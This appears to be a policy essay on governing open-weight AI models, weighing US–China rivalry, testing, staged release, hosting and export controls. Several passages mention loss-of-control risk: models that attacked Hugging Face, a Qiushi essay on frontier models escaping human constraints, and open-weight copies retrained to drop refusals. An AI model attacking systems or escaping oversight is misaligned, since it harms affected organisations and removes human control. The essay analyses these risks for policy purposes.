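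Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that China's government and army value having a model's weights because they can run it offline and train it further on classified data. A ministry with its own data centre can do far more with those weights than a dissident with a laptop. Webster doubts that open-weight models threaten the Communist Party's rule, since anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms that check identities and monitor users. Wide access may therefore help citizens least in the countries where the state is most dangerous to them.

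In a democracy, the government can investigate AI companies, fine them and make them open their models to inspection. Courts and legislators can challenge the government. For example, a customer and members of Congress challenged the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, although the public still hasn't seen a full justification for it.

Companies can also influence the politicians who are supposed to oversee them. According to Platformer, Meta has set up four political action committees to fight state AI laws and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. Zuckerberg says that no one person should decide how superintelligence is deployed, so Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg controls Meta, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors, so this is a much weaker check than an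 outside regulator.

Zuckerberg's plan to give the government unfinished versions of new models is sensible for cybersecurity. But the state would then have each new model first, which is a drawback for anyone who sees the government as the "bad guys."

### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Critics often accuse large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. The venture-capital firm a16z alleged in a 2024 Wall Street Journal op-ed that the real purpose of AI regulation was to "suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". Its main example was a new federal board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. None of the board's 22 members represented a start-up, and all the AI companies on it publicly supported stronger rules on models. The firm also recalled that Microsoft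 questioned the security of open-source software when its own Windows system dominated the market, and that Microsoft's chief executive called the free operating system Linux "a cancer".

Anthropic now faces the same accusation. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* describes critics who call the company's proposals "regulatory capture dressed as national security", arguing that only large laboratories could afford to comply. Uren repeats an Axios report that leading laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. Axios relies on one unnamed source close to the administration, so its report is weak evidence of what any particular company has asked for.

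The charge doesn't fit the laws that California and New York have passed, because they place their heaviest duties only on the largest developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and barely affect start-ups. It fits Howard's licensing board much better, since every newcomer would need permission to compete.

Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing is somewhere in between. The tests would apply to Anthropic's own models too, but a closed model could pass because of safeguards that users can remove from an open-weight model. Anthropic would then benefit if a cheaper open-weight rival failed. The rival's model might also be more dangerous, and we can't judge that from who profits from the rule.

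Companies that oppose restrictions have as much at stake. According to Lawfare, more than 230 companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in the July letter against broad limits on open models. Newton finds that Zuckerberg's policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Chip export controls hold back Meta's Chinese competitors, for instance, and legal protection for distillation would let Meta train its models on the outputs of stronger ones. The investors at a16z have an interest too, because start-ups often build on open models.

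| Company | What it supports | How it could gain | What doesn't fit that motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fast releases, open models, legal distillation | It plans to publish models again and is behind the leading closed developers | It is giving its board a say over releases |
| Nvidia | Freedom to publish weights | People who run their own models need chips | Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to published models |
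| Anthropic | Safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Tests could delay or block cheaper open-weight rivals | The tests would cover its own models, and it opposes a ban on open weights |
| OpenAI | Freedom to publish weights, and early access for defenders | Vetted access brings in customers for its closed models | Free models compete with the ones it sells |

These interests are a reason to check each company's factual claims, but they matter less when companies with opposite interests agree. Anthropic and Meta, for example, both accept that nobody can recall published weights. Positions that could hurt a person's own employer are also informative. Platformer reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed a statement in July asking the US government to develop a way to slow AI development. Their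 concern is hard to explain as a plan to protect incumbents.

### How much does a month matter?

The main concern in the argument about rival states is that regulation would delay American developers. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", because people want the most advanced model available. He warns that any policy that delays American releases by even a month could put American leadership at significant risk. If China then led, its government might have stronger models for war and surveillance, and much of the world might rely on systems that reflect its values.

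If the best Chinese models are four to seven months behind American ones, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for hacking in July, delaying all American AI development by a month would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. But testing before release delays only the release. The developer can still use the model for its own research and to train the next one, and competitors can't distill the model until they have access to it. A later release might therefore slow down companies that rely on distillation, although the American developer would lose sales in the meantime.

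OpenAI's two training pauses, which together lasted almost a month, are a small test of the claim. Even so, in December its GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated network that the best open-weight model had failed to breach. OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pauses, and a month-long nationwide halt could have a larger effect, since other American companies kept working during OpenAI's.

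The two countries also differ in spending and computing power, which a month can't change. Cheung and Wang cite figures that put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies and under $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents. They also quote Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Two years is much longer than the gap in test results, perhaps because Chinese companies make up for scarce chips with efficient methods and distillation. If Liang is right about computing, chip export controls matter far more to the race than a few weeks of safety testing.

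Zuckerberg writes that American laboratories may sometimes be more than a few months ahead, and that taking more time to reduce new risks could then be safer. He prefers close cooperation with the government to a fixed review period for every model. His position allows some delay, but it lets the companies and officials of the day decide when the lead is long enough to justify it.

### Hedlin's case for American open models

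Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so an American ban on publishing would leave that market to them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks this would make the world less safe. Companies and researchers abroad want models that are cheap and that they can alter and run privately, and closed American models can't fully replace those. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models instead, and to share its methods with China much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He makes three proposals:

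- The government would promise to pay developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, but the total would have to be in the tens of billions of dollars.
- Federal agencies would prefer secure American open-weight models for work in which they need to customise a model or run it themselves.
- Closed developers would consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distill their models.

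No developer has yet published a frontier model with safeguards that last. The first proposal suits this unsolved problem because a government that pays only for results wouldn't lose its money if every attempt failed. But the government would need a demanding test. If the test measured only how often a model refuses harmful requests, taxpayers could end up paying for safeguards that a user can remove in an afternoon.

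A safer American model also wouldn't stop a criminal from choosing a less safe Chinese one. Hedlin's plan would reduce misuse mainly if Chinese developers adopted the American methods, or if the two governments agreed on shared standards. He argues that agreement would be easier if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because their commitments would be comparable. Without such models, the United States could appear to be using safety as an excuse to cripple China's industry. The argument is plausible, but the plan means paying for more powerful open-weight models now in the hope of an agreement later.

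### Is China holding back too?

American restraint will achieve little if China intends to publish everything its companies can build. President Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 drew attention for this reason. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also said AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

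Webster rejects the idea that Xi has committed China to open weights whatever the risk. He thinks the government wants both openness and control, and hasn't decided how to balance them. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reaches a similar conclusion. The speech's line about open source is very similar to one in a 2023 Chinese policy document, and Sheehan would have expected a stronger endorsement if leaders were fully committed to open source. He also cautions that "loss of control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including the state losing control of technology and people losing control of an AI system.

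Events in 2026 have pointed in both directions.

| Date (2026) | Event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| May | A scholar proposes three levels of control at a Supreme People's Court roundtable | Control |
| Early July | Reuters reports that the Commerce Ministry has discussed curbing foreign access to top models | Control |
| 17 July | Xi's speech | Both |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3 | Openness |
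| August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay | Openness |
| 3 November | The planning agency promises faster work on a general AI law | Control |
| 4 November | Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro | Openness |
| 16 November | A Communist Party journal warns of threats to human survival | Control |

Nearly all the steps towards control are talks, plans or essays, while the steps towards openness are actual model releases. The scholar's proposal, which Cheung and Wang describe, is not law. It would let developers release basic models after filing with the authorities, require security assessments and export controls for frontier models, and generally keep the most sensitive ones closed. The Commerce Ministry's options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, but Chinese companies have gone on publishing models. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*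 (2026) reports that China still has no single national law on AI, and that the planned one would come with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

#### Why Beijing allows open weights

China has practical reasons to let its companies publish their models. Developers around the world improve the models for free, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips, and Chinese chipmakers can design chips around them. Cheung and Wang quote a Z.ai executive as saying that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". But Chinese companies don't publish every model. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a paid service before returning to open weights with Qwen 3.8.

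Webster suggests that the government might change its mind after a serious cyberattack on China, or after proof that someone had used a model to help make a biological weapon, though officials might respond by requiring better safeguards instead of banning publication. Chinese experts have told him that the Americans, being ahead, will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block Chinese releases. If so, Chinese officials may become more cautious as their companies catch up. The earlier *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that the balance between growth and control has shifted in cycles with China's view of its own technological and economic strength.

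#### The Qiushi essay

In November, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people didn't expect, and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

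But the essay doesn't call for slowing down. It argues for letting industry experiment within firm safety limits, and it attacks unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. The Chinese AI industry doesn't seem inclined to slow down either. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". So although the essay is good evidence that fear of losing control isn't confined to American companies with something to sell, it gives little reason to think China would match an American pause.

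The argument about rival states is strongest against a rule that would stop American laboratories from building better models while Chinese laboratories continued. It is much weaker against a rule on testing models or publishing their weights, because such a rule wouldn't prevent the US government from using the strongest American models. Keeping those models' weights private also stops China's army from getting them, unless it can steal them.

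### Have treaties worked despite violators?

If neither country wants to hold back alone, they could agree to do it together. Sceptics object that treaties bind only governments that keep their word, which is the slogan's argument applied to states instead of criminals. In a 2015 article for The Conversation, a campaigner for a ban on autonomous weapons answered that international bans had kept blinding lasers off the battlefield, although both China and the United States had developed them. He added that some countries had broken or refused to join the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but stigma had still limited the use of these weapons, and governments had destroyed 46 million landmines.

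The record looks less encouraging now. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. This fits the argument about rival states, since the countries leaving were those most exposed to a rival outside the treaty, but most members stayed.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived a far worse violation. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and didn't go back to them. Staying out was easier because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. Governments expect AI to be very useful, so they would be much more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement, or to leave it if they suspected a rival was cheating.

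A developer that publishes a dangerous model gives it to every government and criminal who wants a copy, whereas a country that makes banned landmines adds only to its own stock. A treaty on publishing weights would therefore need the support of every country with a developer near the frontier. At present that mainly means the United States and China. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate than one that needs nearly 200 signatures, but useless if either country refused.

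Inspectors would have some advantages. A frontier developer needs a very large data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, which is hard to hide, and a government couldn't secretly let its companies post weights publicly online. It would be much harder to verify that a country wasn't training a military model in a data centre it had declared for another use.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to start with something less demanding than a treaty. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

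- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham says elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which responds to the fear that a few companies will control it. But the G20 includes governments that weren't freely elected, and they would also have a say in the compact. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so a country could sign and do little.

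The compact would also have to deal with open weights. Taken literally, the first aim is hard to reconcile with publishing any model capable enough to need such intervention, because the developer couldn't intervene in other people's copies. China may resist that reading, since Xi asked other countries in one speech both to encourage open source and to keep AI under control.

Incident reporting looks more achievable. The Qiushi essay criticizes the lack of a common international standard for reporting software flaws, which it says delayed the response when flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. Independent checks will probably be harder to agree on. The essay says each country should choose its own way of regulating AI, and proposes building trust first through less sensitive work such as disaster relief and public health monitoring.

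The US and Chinese governments have made a tentative start on limiting AI together. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's short account of the meeting gives little more detail.

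Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Manchester summit is due in November 2027, though the timetable could still change, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with the hacking abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra before the summit.

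## Which rules work even if malicious actors ignore them?

Even if criminals ignore a rule, it can reduce the harm they do as long as it binds someone they depend on. A hacker may depend on the company that trained a model or the one that rents out the chips, and someone trying to make a virus may need a laboratory supplier. The value of such a rule depends on who has to comply, how a determined person could get around the people it binds, and what honest users lose.

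### Duties on frontier developers

Harris estimated in 2023 that hundreds or thousands of armies, crime syndicates and terrorist groups might misuse AI, but that very few of them could train a model nearly as good as the best ones companies were publishing. A regulator therefore has only a handful of companies to supervise. It can require them to contain dangerous tests, report accidents and allow only monitored access to hazardous abilities.

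Criminals can still download any model published by a developer outside the regulator's reach, so these duties limit misuse only where the supervised companies' models are more capable than those. Whatever criminals do, the duties can also prevent accidents like the intrusion into Hugging Face.

The burden on honest developers depends on the threshold at which the duties apply. California and New York set their thresholds so high that only the largest companies have heavy duties. Harris suggested several alternative criteria for classing a model as higher-risk, including a training cost above $100,000 or more than 10 billion parameters. At $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, $100,000 rents 64 chips for three to six weeks, which means that many university groups would have to register their models. A threshold that low would burden the harmless developers the slogan is meant to defend.

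Some people want to go much further. danielms points to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development. Criminals ignoring a pause wouldn't undermine it, because gangs don't train frontier models. The more serious objection is that China might not pause.

### Protecting the weights

A security standard could require developers to limit which employees can copy a model's weights, keep the weights on isolated machines and watch for large outgoing transfers. These measures would stop amateurs and probably most gangs. A major state's best hackers or an employee with access might still steal the weights.

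Customers would notice almost no difference, but researchers inside the company would work more slowly. The standard matters most for models that nobody outside the company can use yet, because a thief would gain something they couldn't download. It doesn't address models whose developers plan to publish the weights.

### Testing before publication

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for mandatory safety testing of every model, Chinese or not. For an open-weight model, the testing has to include a copy retrained not to refuse requests, like the one OpenAI made of gpt-oss.

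Many companies adopted voluntary policies of this kind after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The company promises to apply a stated safeguard if a model crosses a stated threshold, and the strictest safeguard may be not to release the model. Zhang notes that nobody knows whether companies would keep these promises under commercial pressure. Governments have recognised that restricting publication is one of the strongest safeguards, but they have no clear procedure for doing it.

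Zhang suggests that, before testing, developers write down which attacker they are worried about, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes its results can decide afterwards that only an unusually skilled attacker could have produced them.

A testing law also has to specify what happens when the results are unclear, and this choice could matter more than the tests themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that a clear answer might soon be impossible. Developers could publish a model with results like these if the law permits publication unless tests prove danger, but they may be unable to publish any very capable model if it requires proof of safety.

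A determined attacker can wait for a comparable model from a developer that ignores the law. Honest users also have to wait, and if a model fails, they can't run a private copy of it.

### Staged release

A developer can give access to a model gradually, first to vetted partners, then to paying customers through an interface, and finally to everyone as a download. Casper and colleagues point out that this lets the developer see unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before publication.

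Attackers can wait for the last stage, so staging reduces harm only if defenders use the time before it, and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave them only two weeks. A law could set a longer minimum wait, or allow publication once the makers of the most widely used software had fixed the flaws the model found. The second option would give everyone who wants the model a reason to help with the fixes, but one slow software company could delay the release.

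### How a developer could decide

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 is for open-weight models close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues divide the work into six stages, which a developer might apply to a model that is good at hacking as follows:

1. Identify the risks. A gang could use the model to build exploits, and an honest company could damage its safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it.
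2. Set thresholds. "Red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" give early warning of them.
3. Analyse the model. The developer removes the refusals, trains a copy to attack computers, gives outside auditors full access, and compares the results with what people can already get. It tests again if it changes the training data, the model's tools or the way it plans to release the model.
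4. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Reduce the risk, for example by filtering the training data or limiting who gets access.
6. Assign responsibility inside the company, publish the test results, and work with the sites that will host the model.

The developer sets the thresholds by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the harm. Publishing the weights increases the risk from the first two factors, so Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

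| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or only to vetted users or through an interface |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retrained copy builds working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts and the best downloadable model does so in 3 per cent. Publishing the model would then add considerable risk. If closed models had reached 12 per cent five months earlier, and defenders had used them to fix most of the serious flaws, the developer might choose yellow and release the model to vetted partners first. If defenders had fixed almost nothing, the same model could belong in red.

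The framework has no formula for combining the four considerations and relies on a "holistic judgment", which gives a company that wants to publish a lot of discretion. But developers following it should also review the total risk from successive releases, as OpenAI's researchers had advised.

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai published the full weights after two weeks, and versions without refusals appeared within days. Under the framework, full publication is justified only if such versions are acceptably safe. Z.ai didn't break the framework, which came out three months after the release, but the example shows that staging can easily delay full publication for a short time without changing the decision to publish.

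The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. This is questionable, since OpenAI could shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face only because it held every copy.

### Cloud and hosting companies

Few criminals own the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2, so most would have to rent it. Stout, who opposes export controls on models, thinks the firms that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. In June 2026 the International Center for Law & Economics likewise argued that the debate pays too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring.

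What these companies can do depends on what they rent out. A company that runs the model for its customers can examine their requests and close their accounts. One that rents out bare machines may know only who is paying and how many chips they use. A customer who wants 10,000 chips for a month is easy to notice, but one who rents eight to run GLM-5.2 looks like thousands of others. Identity checks on cloud customers are therefore more useful for detecting large training runs than for detecting criminals who use a finished model.

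A determined attacker could buy a machine, use a false identity or rent from a host in another country. Honest customers would give up some privacy and might have harmless requests refused. If every host filtered hacking requests strictly, a small company under attack could be refused help, as Hugging Face's responders were, and lack the hardware to run its own copy of the model.

Rules can also target sites that offer weights for download. Tse and colleagues see these sites as a natural place for access controls, but warn that a model's restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Harris describes an early case, GPT-4Chan, which its creator trained to imitate hateful posts from an internet forum. Hugging Face eventually removed it, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it remained available elsewhere.

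Removal is most useful when many offenders are casual users, as with sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

By September, according to Lawfare, the options under discussion in Washington included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". American hosts would probably drop the models, and their law-abiding customers would lose the cheapest way to run them, while criminals could still use a host abroad.

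### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code needs the DNA as well as instructions. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

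Attackers could evade DNA screening by splitting an order into short pieces, buying a machine that makes DNA, or using AI to redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything on the screening list. They could also order from a supplier that doesn't screen. Even if nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who knows which ones don't can avoid screening every time, so voluntary screening is much weaker than the share of companies taking part suggests.

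A 2024 US framework tied screening to federal research funding, so it didn't cover purchases made with private money. Requiring every supplier and every maker of DNA machines to screen would close that gap within one country, but it wouldn't cover foreign suppliers. Harris wanted a legally binding deadline for suppliers and other companies that attackers might exploit, with a pause on new open releases in the meantime. But governments can require screening without the pause. Most researchers would barely notice the screening, because most orders look nothing like a dangerous virus. The few who work with such viruses would have to explain their orders.

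### Punishing harmful use

Laws against fraud, hacking and making weapons can reduce harm even though criminals break them, as long as police arrest offenders, seize their money or deter others from trying.

Punishing misuse depends on finding the offender. Someone who uses a closed model leaves records with its developer, while someone who runs a private copy may leave none. Police also can't arrest hackers whose government protects them. After a biological attack, a conviction would come too late for the victims.

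Harris would also hold developers liable for negligence and for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. Liability gives a company with assets in the country a reason to be careful, even if the criminal never appears in court. It is harder to apply when someone outside the company has modified the model, and Tse and colleagues describe responsibility in those cases as unsettled.

### Where export controls can reach

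Khawam argues in Lawfare (September 2026) that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints", meaning places where someone can still refuse to supply something. By this principle, controls would work much better on some of the things governments have tried to restrict than on others.

Chips are the clearest chokepoint because few companies make them, but controls on them may only have delayed Z.ai. Whoever holds a closed model's weights can also refuse to hand them over. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Lennart Heim, an AI and computing power specialist, said on a Lawfare podcast at the time that no public model had reached that level. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

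Access to a hosted model is another possible chokepoint, because the developer can switch it off. The Commerce Department used this chokepoint against Anthropic on 12 June, on a doubtful legal basis, but the restriction was later reversed. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes from the reversal that such restrictions are hard to sustain while people can get comparable abilities elsewhere. They also give foreign customers a reason to leave. Graylin and Rosenwasser report in Lawfare that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

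Once model weights are published, there is no single point at which a regulator can block access to them. A government could forbid its own developers to publish weights in future, but Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that developers would then have to check every customer, which would end open access and do little about misuse at home. A Chinese developer could also keep publishing.

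Export controls can interfere with safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. For example, a company might test its model less thoroughly if it needs a licence before a foreign expert can see hazardous biological information.

### Would licensing weights restrict speech?

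A US law that required a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, which means requiring official permission to publish. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled against licensing for encryption source code on this ground, but the court later withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case.

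Lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning extends to weights:

- Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks it generally doesn't, since people don't use weights to express ideas to each other.
- Another essay in Lawfare replies that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government has to show that a restriction is narrow and serves a compelling purpose.
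- TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also appeals to the public's right to information and to a right of editorial control.
- Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. If ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, nobody at OpenAI need agree, so the answer is hard to treat as one person's message to another. But the essay accepts that some laws on AI could be unconstitutional.

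Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so it might raise First Amendment problems even if courts agreed that weights are unprotected.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that nobody knows whether courts will treat model weights as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because those protections would give the system a better chance of surviving if courts later decided that weights are speech.

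American law already has a pattern for reviewing material before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must, within a short, fixed time, either approve a film or go to court to block it. The censor must carry the burden of proof there, and the court must rule promptly. Under a similar rule for model weights, an agency might have 30 days to examine a model and would then have to let the developer publish it or persuade a judge to block it. This would answer part of the complaint about the June letter to Anthropic, which wasn't based on a published standard. However, a judge might have to decide quickly about a danger that experts can't measure well, and the government might have to reveal secret evidence.

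The Trump administration seems to have taken a different course. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's new AI framework as a de facto licensing system. The administration hadn't published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

The free-speech question mainly affects rules on publication. Security standards, DNA screening and laws against hacking don't require anyone to get permission to publish.

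### Measures that restrict nobody

Governments can also reduce harm by funding repairs to widely used open-source software, replacements for old equipment that no longer gets updates, and help for small utilities installing fixes. AI developers can give defenders early access to new models. These measures don't depend on criminals obeying them, and once a flaw is repaired, neither gangs nor foreign spies can exploit it.

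Fixing software flaws would be a good use of public money because maintainers are already far behind on the ones that AI has found. The money should also pay for installing the fixes.

In Tse and colleagues' framework, repairs increase the harm society can absorb, so a model in the yellow zone could move to green. Supporters of open weights therefore have their own reason to want this spending. Hedlin would also spend public money on the models themselves, by paying American developers for safer open-weight models.

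### Which rules does the argument defeat?

| Measure | Who must comply | What a determined actor can still do | Cost to legitimate users | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on frontier developers | A few companies | Use a model from elsewhere | Some delay | Weakens the case on misuse, not on accidents |
| Security for closed weights | Closed developers | Steal them with a state's resources or an insider | Almost none | Untouched |
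| Tests before publication | Developers near the frontier | Wait for an untested foreign model | Delay, or no private copy | Weakened |
| Staged release | Open developers | Wait | Delay | Weakened |
| Checks by cloud and hosting companies | Those companies | Buy hardware or go abroad | Privacy, refused requests | Weakened |
| Removal of models made for abuse | Download sites | Find another copy | Almost none | Slightly weakened |
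| DNA screening | DNA suppliers | Find one that doesn't screen | Questions about a few orders | Untouched if nearly all screen |
| Punishment of harmful use | Everyone | Hide, or work from a safe country | None | Untouched |
| Export controls on chips | Chipmakers and data centres | Smuggle chips or make their own | Higher costs abroad | Weakened for states; irrelevant to gangs |
| Controls on weights already public | Download sites and users | Keep or copy the file | The model | Defeated |
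| Repairs and early access | Nobody | Attack what remains unrepaired | None, but taxpayers pay | Untouched |

The argument holds against controls on weights that are already public, including a ban on American companies using Chinese models that anyone can download. People who obey such rules lose access to the model, but almost every criminal who wants it can still use it. These rules might serve other purposes, such as protecting customers' data or punishing unlawful distillation, but they can't do much to prevent misuse.

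The earlier worked example gives a threshold for the weakened rules. If a rule makes each remaining attacker 10 per cent more harmful, it has to take the model away from more than one attacker in eleven to reduce total harm. A testing rule could easily meet this threshold while only closed developers have an ability, then fail a few months later when a foreign developer publishes a model with the same ability. A government could write an expiry date into such a rule, or require officials to check regularly whether a comparable model is available for download.

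Staged release has a lower threshold to meet, because vetted defenders can use the model while everyone else waits. Whether it meets that threshold depends heavily on China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. If Beijing required its developers to hold back dangerous models for several months, attackers anywhere would have far fewer places to get one during that time.
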